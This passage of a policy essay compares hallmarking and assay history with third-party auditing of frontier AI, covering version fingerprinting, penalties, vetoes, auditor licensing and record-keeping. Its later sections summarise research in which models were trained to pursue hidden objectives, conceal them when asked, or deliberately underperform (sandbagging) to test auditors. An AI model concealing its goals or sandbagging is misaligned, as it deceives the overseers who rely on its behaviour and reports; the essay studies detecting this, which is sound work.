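In ordinary speech, "hallmark" has come to mean much more than the mark certifies. Hayden's *Chats on Old Silver* observes that "hall-mark" had become synonymous with genuineness. An AI developer could benefit from the same confusion. Suppose an evaluator finds no evidence that a model can help with cyberattacks, and the developer then advertises the model as "independently tested for safety". The statement is defensible, but a parent choosing a chatbot for a child could easily take it as an endorsement, even though the evaluator never looked at how the model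 talks to children.

British shops have to display the official hallmarking notice in full and unaltered. Evaluators could similarly write a short summary of what they tested, what they found and what they did not examine, and their contracts could require a developer that mentions the test in public to print the whole summary.

### Tying an AI verdict to one version

An AI evaluator has no physical object to stamp, and a developer can change a model without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and people start using it differently.

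Suppose an evaluator tests a model that cannot browse the web and has a filter for questions about dangerous pathogens. A month later, the developer gives the model a browser and loosens the filter. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are the same, but the evaluator's report no longer describes what customers are using. A report needs to identify the version of the weights, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the tools it could use and the safeguards that were switched on.

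Cryptographic fingerprints could protect a sample of saved models from tampering, and they can also tie a report to one version of a model. A common method, SHA-256, gives each file a 256-bit number as its fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. The evaluator could fingerprint the weights and a file listing the instructions, tools and safeguards, then print both fingerprints in the report.

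The evaluator could also add a digital signature to the report, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Twinam could imitate a leopard's head from the marks on old silver, but a forger cannot work out a secret key from the signatures made with it, so he would have to steal the key. Transposition also becomes harder, because the fingerprints won't match if a developer attaches a signed report to a different model.

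Most customers can't make that comparison, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. They depend on someone with inside access to confirm that the model in use is the one in the report. If the weights are public, anyone can make the comparison, at least until somebody modifies their copy.

A fingerprint of a model's weights can't show whether a change to the model matters. Developers often round the weights to make the model cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint completely but may barely affect the model's behaviour. Giving the model a new browser can matter a great deal, yet it leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Somebody has to set a rule for which changes call for a new test, as hallmarking law does with its 5-gram threshold for silver.

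The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, one that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes) and adding a feature. The developer would have to publish a new report on the changed model before or when deploying it.

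The definition is rather circular, since a change is substantial if it requires an assessment, but the developer must know whether a change is substantial to know what to report. None of the examples involves removing a safeguard, though that could be the most dangerous change. An official in the Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. The developer would still make the first decision in each case, under a process described in its own safety framework, whereas a jeweller who wants to alter a new hallmarked ring has to ask an assay office first. The developer would have a reason to call a change minor, much as an eighteenth-century silversmith had a reason to keep his coffee pot away from the Hall.

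The new report would not have to include an outside test either, only a statement of how far the developer had used a third party. An outside verdict could therefore stay in circulation after the model had changed, until the next scheduled assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one fails, which is close to the British rule on altered silver.

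### Who signs

The FRONTIER Act is stronger on naming the people responsible. The lead auditor would have to sign the yearly compliance audit to certify its results. In an IVO's report, the lead partner or an equivalent official would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment had followed the regulations. An IVO could subcontract part of the work but would remain responsible for all of it.

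A named signatory serves the same purpose as the original date letter. If a report turns out to be badly wrong three years later, anyone can find out who vouched for it and recheck that person's other reports, even if the lead auditor has moved to another firm. If the lead auditor changes partway through an engagement, the report should show who was responsible for which part, as the dot under the *k* did in 1567.

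The bill has no close equivalent of the sponsor's mark. Large developers would have to file yearly disclosure statements, and the government would publish a list of those that filed. This list resembles the register of sponsors at Goldsmiths' Hall, but a sponsor's mark is on the article itself. For AI, the equivalent could be a statement, signed by a senior employee of the developer, that the fingerprinted model is the one the company will release, with the tools and safeguards listed. The developer would then be responsible for having submitted the right model, and the evaluator for the test.

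Neither signature should be a permanent mark on an AI product, because the developer can replace the model. A silver beaker from 2018 will still be 925 silver in 2118, so its mark can be permanent. An AI product should carry something more like the Indian code, leading to a public record of the version tested, the date, the two signatories and whether the verdict still applies. The London office can strike through a false hallmark only if someone brings in the silver, but an evaluator who learned that a model had been replaced could withdraw the verdict the same day by changing the record.

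## Penalties and the power to stop a sale

An evaluator can withdraw a verdict in a day, but a developer has little reason to care unless the withdrawal has consequences for it. In hallmarking, an assay office could refuse to mark a substandard article and could also break it, and a court could fine or imprison the maker. Forgers of marks faced separate and much harsher punishments, including death for a time. Refusal, the least dramatic of these penalties, probably did the most to keep silver up to standard.

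### Harsh penalties, few convictions

People who made coins faced the harshest penalties. The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle records that Henry I summoned England's moneyers to Winchester at Christmas 1124 and had their right hands cut off for striking bad pennies. Later kings treated senior officials more leniently. CoinsWeekly's *United Kingdom's smallest and largest coins go on trial* (2015) reports that a Master of the Mint went to prison for six weeks in 1318. Modern legislation sets no penalty for a bad verdict at the Trial of the Pyx.

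Counterfeiters faced harsher penalties. The *Broad Coin Act* of 1732 made counterfeiting certain gold coins high treason, punishable by death. Parliament made forging a hallmark a capital offence in the 1750s, although Skyjems' *The 1738 Plate Offences Act*, a jeweller's encyclopedia entry, attributes the death penalty to the 1738 Act. It is unclear how often, if ever, courts imposed it. Later laws generally imposed transportation to a penal colony instead. The Irish Statute Book's *Plate Assay Act, 1783* set seven years' transportation for counterfeiting a punch or moving a mark, with a fine or prison as alternatives. In 1973 Parliament set the maximum penalty for counterfeiting a hallmark at ten years in prison.

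The fraud of moving old marks to new plate seems to have been fairly widespread despite a £500 fine and, later, transportation, according to A Small Collection of Antique Silver, a collectors' website. The fine was more than 700 times the 14 shillings in duty that a silversmith could save on a 30-ounce coffee pot, so even a one in 700 chance of paying it should have deterred him. Either the real chance was smaller, or silversmiths gave the risk little thought. Many couldn't have paid £500 anyway.

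To make detection more likely, the 1732 coin law also offered £40, more than many labourers earned in a year, to anyone who caught and successfully prosecuted a counterfeiter. The reward gave a forger's neighbours and accomplices a reason to report him, but it also encouraged false accusations.

### Why refusing the mark worked

An assay office could refuse to mark a piece with too little silver without going to court or establishing whether the maker had cheated, misjudged his alloy or bought bad metal. Prosecutors of forgers often had to prove what the accused knew. The Irish Statute Book's *Plate Assay (Ireland) Act, 1807*, for example, punished people who dealt in plate "knowing" that its marks were forged. The Goldsmiths' Company could not prove such knowledge against the dealer Reuben Lyon in 1898.

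Refusal was also cheap, because the office was testing the article anyway, and it came before the maker had gained anything. This changes the arithmetic of deterrence. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *L* what the cheat loses if someone catches him, and *g* what he gains by cheating. If he keeps the gain either way, as a mint master might, cheating does not pay on average when

*p* × *L* > *g*

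If the test comes before the sale, he gains only when the fraud goes unnoticed, and the condition becomes

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

At the Mint's old rate of 62 shillings to the pound, the coffee pot's 30 ounces of sterling silver were worth £7 15s. A maker who used 900 silver instead of 925 would have saved about 4 shillings. If the office broke the pot, he got the metal back but lost his work on it. If that work was worth £2, the office had to catch only about one such pot in ten for the fraud to lose him money, even without a fine or prosecution. The penalty was also larger for a more elaborate pot, because its maker had more work to lose.

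It is harder to find out how often assay offices broke plate than how often courts convicted forgers, because offices could refuse plate without a trial and their refusals rarely made the news.

However, refusal hurts only a maker who needs the mark. It didn't affect the goldsmiths who sold unmarked buckles and sword hilts in the 1670s, because the assayer never saw their goods. Refusal therefore works only alongside the ban on describing unmarked goods as precious metal. The *Hallmarking Act 1973* defines this offence without mentioning intent, although a schedule to the Act provides a defence.

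### Enforcement in Britain today

Trading Standards officers, who work for local councils, enforce the Act. They can inspect shops, investigate breaches and seize goods. Since 2023 the London Assay Office has funded a project called Operation Stamping It Out, in which a firm called WRi Group helps the officers find unhallmarked jewellery.

After WRi Group made covert purchases at a shop in Camden Market, Trading Standards officers raided it and seized more than 900 pieces of unhallmarked silver jewellery, worth £106,050. The owner pleaded guilty in February 2026. The court fined her £600 and added a £240 surcharge and £1,188.87 in costs, according to the London Assay Office's *Camden Market trader pleads guilty to £100,000 of illegal silver* (2026). The total is about 2% of the silver's value. The seizure was a far heavier penalty, assuming she doesn't get the jewellery back.

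By then the project had visited more than 480 premises and obtained three convictions. The London Assay Office had earlier counted 311 retailers visited and more than 200 verbal or written warnings. This suggests that unhallmarked goods are common in the shops visited, but those shops may not be typical because the project also gathers intelligence on where to look.

Three convictions from 480 visits is one in 160. At those odds, a trader who ignored the law and risked the Camden bill of about £2,029 would face an expected cost of about £13, well below the £72 fee for registering a sponsor's mark. The court penalties therefore deter very little by themselves. The visits probably achieve more, because most shops get advice and time to comply.

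Enforcement is weak partly because councils have less money for it. The British Hallmarking Council's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2025) says that Trading Standards has been cut by more than 50% in a decade and that officers also handle unsafe building materials and e-bike batteries. They still pursue some large cases, including a suspected hallmarking fraud of more than £400,000 that they uncovered in Hull and referred to the Crown Prosecution Service. When somebody opened an unapproved assay office in 2024, a referral to Trading Standards and an informal warning were enough to end its hallmarking.

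Online sales are much harder to stop. An officer can seize stock from a shop in Camden, but not from a seller abroad who posts each ring directly to the customer. The UK Assay Offices (2025) argued in an open letter that the 1973 Act does not adequately cover online marketplaces or livestream sales, and that the legal responsibility of marketplace operators is unclear.

### What a fine deters

Most AI laws rely on fines. A $1 million fine, even if certain, deters only violations that would earn a company less than $1 million. The EU AI Act allows a fine of 3% of global turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. If the chance of detection is 10%, that fine deters only violations that would earn the company less than $30 million.

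A company with that turnover takes in about $27 million a day. If breaking a rule let it release a model early, and the model raised its revenue by a tenth, the extra revenue would pass $30 million after 11 days. (Some of that revenue would go on costs, so the true break-even point comes somewhat later.)

| Measure | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None; developers need no approval |
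| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None; developers need no approval |
| Illinois SB 315 | $3 million for later violations | None; the yearly audit is not a condition of release |
| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict market access |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), audit and reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | A court can order the developer to comply |
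| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |

The state maximums may understate the risk to a developer. FPF, which compared the state laws with an earlier federal draft, notes that the state laws do not clearly cap penalties for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so a state might be able to penalise several violations at once. A developer that breaks the law may also lose customers or face private lawsuits.

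Daily fines are stronger because the penalty grows while the violation lasts. But a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose less than 4% of it to a fine of $1 million a day, so it could treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Ignoring an emergency order would cost it about 37% of its revenue, and an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The bill's ban on operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement resembles the rule against selling unmarked silver, but the penalty for breaking it is only $10,000 a day.

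Lawmakers can also raise the chance of detection. FPF notes that SB 53 and SB 315 protect employees who report problems and require developers to let them report anonymously within the company. These protections are a much weaker incentive than a £40 reward, but an employee may know about a skipped safety test months before an outside auditor could find it.

### What companies do with bad results

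Developers might act on outside findings without the threat of punishment. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that they do. Its four authors extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

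Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The study looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of these, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the outside finding. The study found no such response for 154 of them, or 86%. It also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

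Companies may have acted on some of the findings behind the 86% figure, since a developer can fix a problem quietly or announce the fix without mentioning who found the fault. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant risks, or 43% of the total, would still lack an adequate response. Customers also can't tell which risks those are, whereas everyone knows what happens to a packet of rings that fails at an assay office.

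The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, includes such a procedure. A very large developer would have 14 days after an assessment to describe how it was correcting the problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. The developer would then have to report the IVO's opinion to the Department of Commerce. But the bill penalises failures to respond and false statements more clearly than it penalises leaving a problem unfixed. A developer could respond on time and still release the model with the problem unfixed, unless the danger was grave enough for an emergency order.

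### Who would be able to block a model

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition covers certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but could not itself stop the model. The executive branch, including the President, could restrict a model on those grounds only through this procedure.

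In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a separate House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Neither power is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

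Developers have disagreed about how far such powers should go. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares their proposals from mid-2026. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. OpenAI proposed only an advisory role for the government. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, considers it essential to have a way to stop a dangerous release.

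OpenAI's position may have changed since. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that by September it was backing the FRONTIER Act and talking with Anthropic and Google about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body could refuse to approve a model, but unless a law required its approval, the developer could release the model anyway.

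### The case against a veto

A veto could cause long delays. A jeweller usually gets his rings back within ten working days, while even a limited AI audit takes weeks or months. If a new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, holding it for 30 days would cost a company with $10 billion in turnover about $82 million in revenue. Customers would also go without the model for a month, and might have to keep using an older one with worse safeguards. Supporters of a veto can reply that evaluators could start before the model is finished, especially if they already work inside the company. The cost of a delay also gives the developer a reason to submit a model that will pass, just as the risk of having a pot broken gave a silversmith a reason to submit one that would pass.

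Mistakes by the tester are a more serious problem. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

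Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly fails 10% of the others. It would block 18 dangerous models and 98 acceptable ones, so more than five in six vetoes would be mistakes. The policy could still be worthwhile. If each needless delay cost $82 million and each dangerous model would have caused $1 billion in damage, the mistakes would cost about $8 billion and the vetoes would prevent $18 billion in damage. But if only a third of the dangerous models would have done that damage, the benefit would fall to $6 billion, less than the cost of the mistakes.

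Suppose a different evaluator retests every model that fails, and a model is vetoed only if it fails both tests. If the evaluators' errors are independent, needless vetoes fall from 98 to about 10, while the number of dangerous models blocked falls only from 18 to about 16. Two evaluators who use the same prompts and methods would share many of their errors, so the retest would prevent fewer needless vetoes.

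An official could also abuse a veto, perhaps to punish a company that had annoyed the government. The FRONTIER Act bill partly guards against this. An initial, provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for it. A final order would need written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. But until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover takes in about $1.2 billion in 45 days, so a mistaken order that shut down its main product could do serious damage before a judge considered it.

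Some critics think these proposals are too lenient, because a developer may go ahead until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Hallmarking puts it on the maker. The essay also quotes the UK AI Security Institute's admission that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". But if no test can establish that a model is safe, the hallmarking rule is hard to copy, because a law requiring proof of safety before release would ban every frontier model. Some critics would welcome such a ban, but it would be a moratorium rather than a system of testing.

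A narrower veto would avoid much of this difficulty. A regulator could hold back a model because the developer had not submitted the final version, handed over the test records or given the evaluator the promised access. Checking for these failures is easy and requires no judgement about how dangerous the model is. Similarly, an assay office can decline to mark a brooch until the jeweller sends its missing pin, without having to prove that the pin is bad gold. The law would also need to set a deadline for the evaluator, so that repeated requests for records could not delay a release forever.

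## How the testers themselves are tested

An evaluator that meets its deadline can still be wrong. Assay offices had the same problem. When an assayer passed bad silver, he struck it with the same mark as good silver, so buyers couldn't tell them apart. For English offices outside London, Parliament addressed this with the diet, a locked box of scrapings from the plate an assayer had passed, which someone else could test later.

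### Four grains from every pound

The 1701 Act on provincial assaying, printed in Statutes of the Realm, let an assayer keep eight grains from every troy pound (5,760 grains) of silver he assayed. Four were for the diet box and four covered his waste. A nineteenth-century magazine article reproduced by Dickens Journals Online describes how the Birmingham and Sheffield offices later worked:

1. The assayer scraped off the eight grains and divided them into two equal parcels.
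2. He locked one parcel in his own box and tested the other.
3. If the silver failed, he broke the article. If it passed, he marked it and moved the parcel he had kept into the diet box.
4. Once a year the office sent the diet box to the Mint in London, where the Mint's assay master tested the scrapings.

The 1701 Act required three different locks on the diet box, with the keys divided between the company's wardens and its assayer, so that nobody could open it alone. In 1707 the Mint told the Norwich wardens and their assay master to send their box to the Tower of London at once, and to bring the keys to Westminster at nine in the morning on 28 July, the day of the Trial of the Pyx. Newton and the Mint's *Order to send officers to the London Mint for a pyx trial* explains that they were to unlock the box themselves and watch the test. This would have left them little ground to complain afterwards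 that someone had switched the contents.

If the Mint found "Falshood or Deceit" in the diet, the company forfeited £50. Anyone could sue for the money and keep half. They could recover it from any single member of the company, so every goldsmith in the town had a reason to care how the assayer did his job. The Act capped the fee for plate from other towns at sixpence per troy pound, so £50 equalled the fees on 24,000 ounces. Newcastle, one of the smaller offices, assayed about 12,000 ounces a year in the 1770s, according to Margaret Gill, a historian of the town's silver trade.

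An assayer forfeited double the value of any bad piece he had marked. For a 30-ounce coffee pot, the penalty was about £15, while the fee was at most 1s 3d. According to the Sheffield Assay Office, its first assay master also had to enter into a £500 bond, promising to pay that sum if he failed in his duties.

The diet worked because the assayer set the evidence aside when he made his decision, before anyone had questioned it. By the time the Mint opened the box, the plate had left his office and he could not take a better scraping from it. He also could not know which scrapings the Mint would choose, so he had to be careful with all of them.

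How much the Mint could learn from the box depended on whether it melted the scrapings together or tested them one at a time. Suppose a twentieth of the scrapings came from silver of 900 fineness and the rest from silver of exactly 925. The melted scrapings would assay at 923.75, a shortfall that a slightly careless assay would miss. If the Mint tested them one at a time, each bad scraping would be unmistakable, at 25 parts short. Twenty scrapings drawn at random would have a 64% chance of including a bad one, and 60 would have a 95% chance. But melting is better at exposing an assayer who is a little too lenient with everybody.

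*Draft regulations on hallmarking and provision for regular trials*, a document among Newton's papers at the Newton Project, suggests trying the diet every year for London and every four years for other cities. The company would pay for any deficiency and receive credit for any excess, so an office could make up for passing bad plate by passing other plate that was finer than required. That would not help the person who bought the bad piece.

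Montpellier had used boxed scrapings since 1355 to check its silversmiths. *Old English Plate*, a Victorian handbook, reports that the wardens there kept a separate box for each silversmith and assayed the contents once or twice a year. If a man's scrapings were bad, the town's consuls repeated the assay before handing him over to justice. A bad result in Montpellier identified the silversmith, but in England it pointed to the assayer because the box mixed everybody's silver together.

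### What the box missed

The diet contained scrapings only from plate that had passed, so it could not show whether an assayer was rejecting good silver. London silversmiths accused their assayer, Thomas Kelynge, of doing that in 1583. Two of them said they had refashioned part of some broken plate, sent it back under another maker's mark, and seen it pass. One of them, Henry Colley, cut a piece out of a condemned platter and made it into a small cup, which also passed. These resubmissions tested the assayer, because he didn't know he had seen the silver before. They don't prove he was wrong the first time, because the platter may have failed on its solder or on worse metal elsewhere in it. Colley also complained that Kelynge took up to a quarter of an ounce from a 30-ounce tankard, six times what the 1701 Act would later allow.

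A dishonest assayer could also defeat the diet by filling the box with good scrapings from elsewhere. His oath forbade this, but the three locks protected the scrapings only after he had put them in the box. The diet was therefore better at catching carelessness than fraud. Buying marked plate from a shop and assaying it again avoids this weakness, because the assayer has no part in choosing the sample.

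The largest office, London, was outside this system. According to the National Archives' *Royal Mint*, a catalogue entry for the Mint's records of these trials, the Mint was not responsible for London. The Goldsmiths' Company had tested its own diet there since at least 1561. No outside body routinely tested London's scrapings, although London goldsmiths tested the Mint's coins and the Mint tested the provincial goldsmiths' scrapings.

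The Mint did not always ask for the box. The 1701 Act required an office to send it only if the Lord Chancellor demanded it. William Garnett, a government inspector, visited the Newcastle office in 1851 and later told a parliamentary committee that it had preserved no diet at all. Christian John Reid, one of its wardens, replied that the office had always kept a diet but that the Mint had never sent for it. "Never" is doubtful, since the Mint's order of 1707 summoned Newcastle's officers too, though Reid may have meant within living memory. Neither man was a very good witness, since Garnett had apparently mistaken the man who stamped the plate for the assayer, and Gill shows that Reid misled the committee about how long some of the office's safeguards had existed. If Reid was right about the diet, the office had kept it for decades without anyone checking it.

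Reid was also hiding a theft. Newcastle's assay master, Francis Somerville, had died with £38 12s 8d of the government's silver duty missing. Each parcel of plate arrived with a note of its contents, and Somerville could "borrow" some of the duty and burn enough notes to make the accounts match the remaining cash. He chose notes from silversmiths outside the company, because members might look at the books. Gill worked this out more than a century later by comparing the ledgers with surviving Newcastle silver, and found that at least two earlier assay masters had done the same. The diet could not have exposed these thefts, because there was nothing wrong with the silver.

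### The inquiry of 1773

Parliament had examined the provincial offices once before, when Birmingham and Sheffield petitioned for offices of their own. Revolutionary Players' *Matthew Boulton and the Formation of Birmingham Assay Office* dates the petitions to 1 and 2 February 1773. The London goldsmiths filed a counter-petition, predicting "various Frauds and Deceits" in the two towns. In response, the House of Commons appointed a committee to investigate how all the existing offices assayed and marked plate, as well as frauds by makers and sellers.

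London argued, in part, that provincial assaying was unreliable. Its wardens wrote that it was "fortunate for the Public" that Exeter, Chester and Newcastle marked so little. The committee summoned Newcastle's assay master, Matthew Prior, questioned him in detail about his qualifications and work, and then resolved that his office had been conducted "with Fidelity and Skill". The Newcastle goldsmiths were so relieved that they paid his expenses and gave him five guineas as well.

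The London goldsmiths had accused Birmingham's traders of illegally stamping silver-plated goods as solid silver, but some of the evidence embarrassed London. According to Birmingham City Council's description of the surviving minutes, one tradesman was questioned about London traders who had asked him to commit the same fraud.

In Gill's account, Prior's answers won the committee over. Questioning can expose an assayer who doesn't understand his work, and Prior evidently understood his. But an assayer who can describe a correct assay may still skip it when he is busy, and the Somerville affair shows how much a well-prepared witness can leave out.

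### Inspection, accreditation and comparison tests

According to the National Archives, the Hallmarking Act 1973 replaced the trial of the diets with inspection by the Royal Mint, and for the first time this covered London as well. The Act also created the British Hallmarking Council to supervise the assay offices.

Assay offices now also rely on accreditation, in which an outside body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods to confirm that it is competent to do particular tests. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Birmingham Assay Office's *Our Philosophy* describes its X-ray and fire-assay testing as UKAS-accredited. The office also claims to have no financial interest in the outcome of any test but, unlike accreditation, this is its own assessment.

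The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, expects them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. An organiser sends pieces of the same metal to each one and scores the answers. If *x* is a laboratory's result, *X* the accepted value and *σ* the spread that the organiser considers reasonable, the score is

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 3 in either direction is a failure, and anything in between is a warning. If the metal is 750 parts per thousand gold and *σ* is 0.5 parts per thousand, a laboratory that reports 751.2 gets a warning, with a score of 2.4.

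A comparison test catches a badly adjusted instrument sooner than a yearly test of the diet would. But the staff usually know which sample is the test and may take extra care with it, whereas the diet came from ordinary work, including work the assayer did when he was tired or in a hurry.

### Licensing AI auditors

California's AB 1405 will register AI auditors and keep anyone unregistered out of the business. Registration alone doesn't show that an auditor's conclusions are correct. The Transparency Coalition hopes that reputation will help, as in accounting, and cites Arthur Andersen, which signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Andersen's collapse should frighten other auditors, but it came only after Enron had failed, and an AI auditor's mistake may also stay hidden until the harm is done.

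The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further, at least for IVOs. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would check that developers had fixed faults, how it would keep up with new technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The firms that do the yearly compliance audits would not need a licence, only "demonstrated competence" and no financial ties to the developer.

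The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- Its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- It had lost its independence.
- Its methods had become obsolete.
- It had failed to meet its legal obligations.
- Models it had verified were not adequately safeguarded.

In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure resulted from the developer not carrying out that remedy. This is fair, since an auditor should not lose its business because a client ignored it. But it also rewards an IVO for reporting every weakness it can think of. A report with 200 warnings protects the IVO but may make the three that matter hard to notice. Having to recommend an adequate remedy for each one limits this only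 a little, because recommendations are easy to write.

The sixth ground is also hard to use. The bill counts a model as adequately safeguarded if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an IVO could dispute that calculation for years unless a disaster settled it. The Mint could check an assay office's work by opening the box, without waiting for a customer to complain about a spoon.

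Revocation may also be too severe for ordinary mistakes. If only two or three IVOs had licences, revoking one might leave a developer without its legally required assessor, so officials would hesitate to do it. The 1701 Act's £50 penalty was painful for a small company but did not close the office. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action, which leaves room for something similar.

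### Planting a fault and seeing who finds it

Colley tested an assayer by sending back silver that had already failed. Researchers can test AI auditors more cleanly by training a model to have a particular fault and giving it to people who don't know what the fault is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, even when this made its answers worse for the user. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in these graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the biases and to conceal its objective when asked. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just how to exploit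 particular biases.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer can, and it failed. The result supports giving auditors deep access, but it concerns one fault in one model, and the fourth team may have failed because it was weaker or unluckier, not because it had less access.

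Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which makes many more trials practical. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) set an agent to investigate the same model. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 different faults, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its fault when asked directly. The agent did best with tools that only questioned the model, though tools for examining its internal workings sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent. Faults taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught by example.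 The three teams in 2025 may therefore have succeeded partly because of the kind of fault they faced, and partly because they could search the training data.

Those studies mostly measure whether an auditor finds a fault that is there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, also included innocent models. One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another group could not reliably identify which ones. Further training usually restored the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the innocent models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

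A licensing body could test applicants in the same way. It would need to include models with no planted faults, because an auditor who failed every model would catch all the faulty ones. Including them would also expose an IVO that protected itself with long lists of warnings. The samples would be small, so the results would be imprecise. An auditor who found eight of ten planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Twenty full audits at the lowest assurance level, at $300,000–$600,000 each, would cost $6–12 million, so most of these tests would have to be short exercises.

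Planted faults are also limited to those that somebody thinks of, so an auditor may become good at finding the kinds that researchers know how to plant and still miss one that arises by accident. Like the staff in a comparison test, auditors may also try harder if they know they are being tested. To test auditors without their knowledge, a regulator could arrange with a developer to include a doctored model among the versions that an auditor sees in an ordinary engagement.

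### What an AI diet would hold

An AI diet would complement planted faults by checking the auditor's real work. For each verdict, the auditor would set aside:

- the exact model version tested, with its instructions, tools and safeguards
- every test run, including failed and discarded ones, with the prompt, the output and the score
- the auditor's notes and first conclusions, from before the developer replied to them
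- any requests for access that the developer refused.

The auditor would deposit all this before issuing the verdict, and would include every run, whether it went well or badly for the model. The silver diet left out rejected plate, so it could not have settled the complaints against Kelynge. Numbering the runs in sequence and lodging the list with the regulator each day would make it hard to destroy an inconvenient record, as Somerville did when he burned a note.

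A second evaluator would later draw items at random. If the first auditor had wrongly scored one transcript in 20, rereading 60 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, as with the scrapings. Rereading is easy because a transcript doesn't change. Rerunning the old model is harder because it may answer the same question differently each time, and someone has to keep the software and hardware it needs. For reruns, the second evaluator should therefore compare failure rates, with a stated margin of error, rather than individual answers.

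The strongest objection to keeping old models and test records for re-examination is secrecy. Old model versions are worth stealing, and the test records may include private conversations or instructions for a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act bill would let a developer forbid its compliance auditor to copy, keep or remove materials, or even to take notes. An auditor who complied might leave with little that anyone could check later. The developer would have to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. But a re-examiner would need the evidence behind the report, just as rechecking a hallmark this way requires the scrapings of metal that were tested.

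The box could stay on the developer's premises, encrypted, while the regulator held fingerprints of its contents. The developer, the auditor and the regulator would each hold part of the key. The 1701 Act required all three keys, but the same rule here would let an AI developer block a re-examination by withholding its part, so it would be better if any two parts could open the box. The developer and the auditor could then open it without the regulator, but the fingerprints would reveal any change they made.

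Storage would cost little. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. At two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly the ordinary price of cloud storage, one copy costs about $480 a year and a hundred cost $48,000. Protecting the copies from theft and paying skilled people to review the records would each cost more. Rereading 60 transcripts might take a few days if each records a short conversation, but weeks if each records ten hours of work by an agent. The regulator would need a budget for this from the start, or it might leave the copies and records unexamined, as the Mint apparently left Newcastle's boxes unopened.

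## Who pays, appoints and governs the testers

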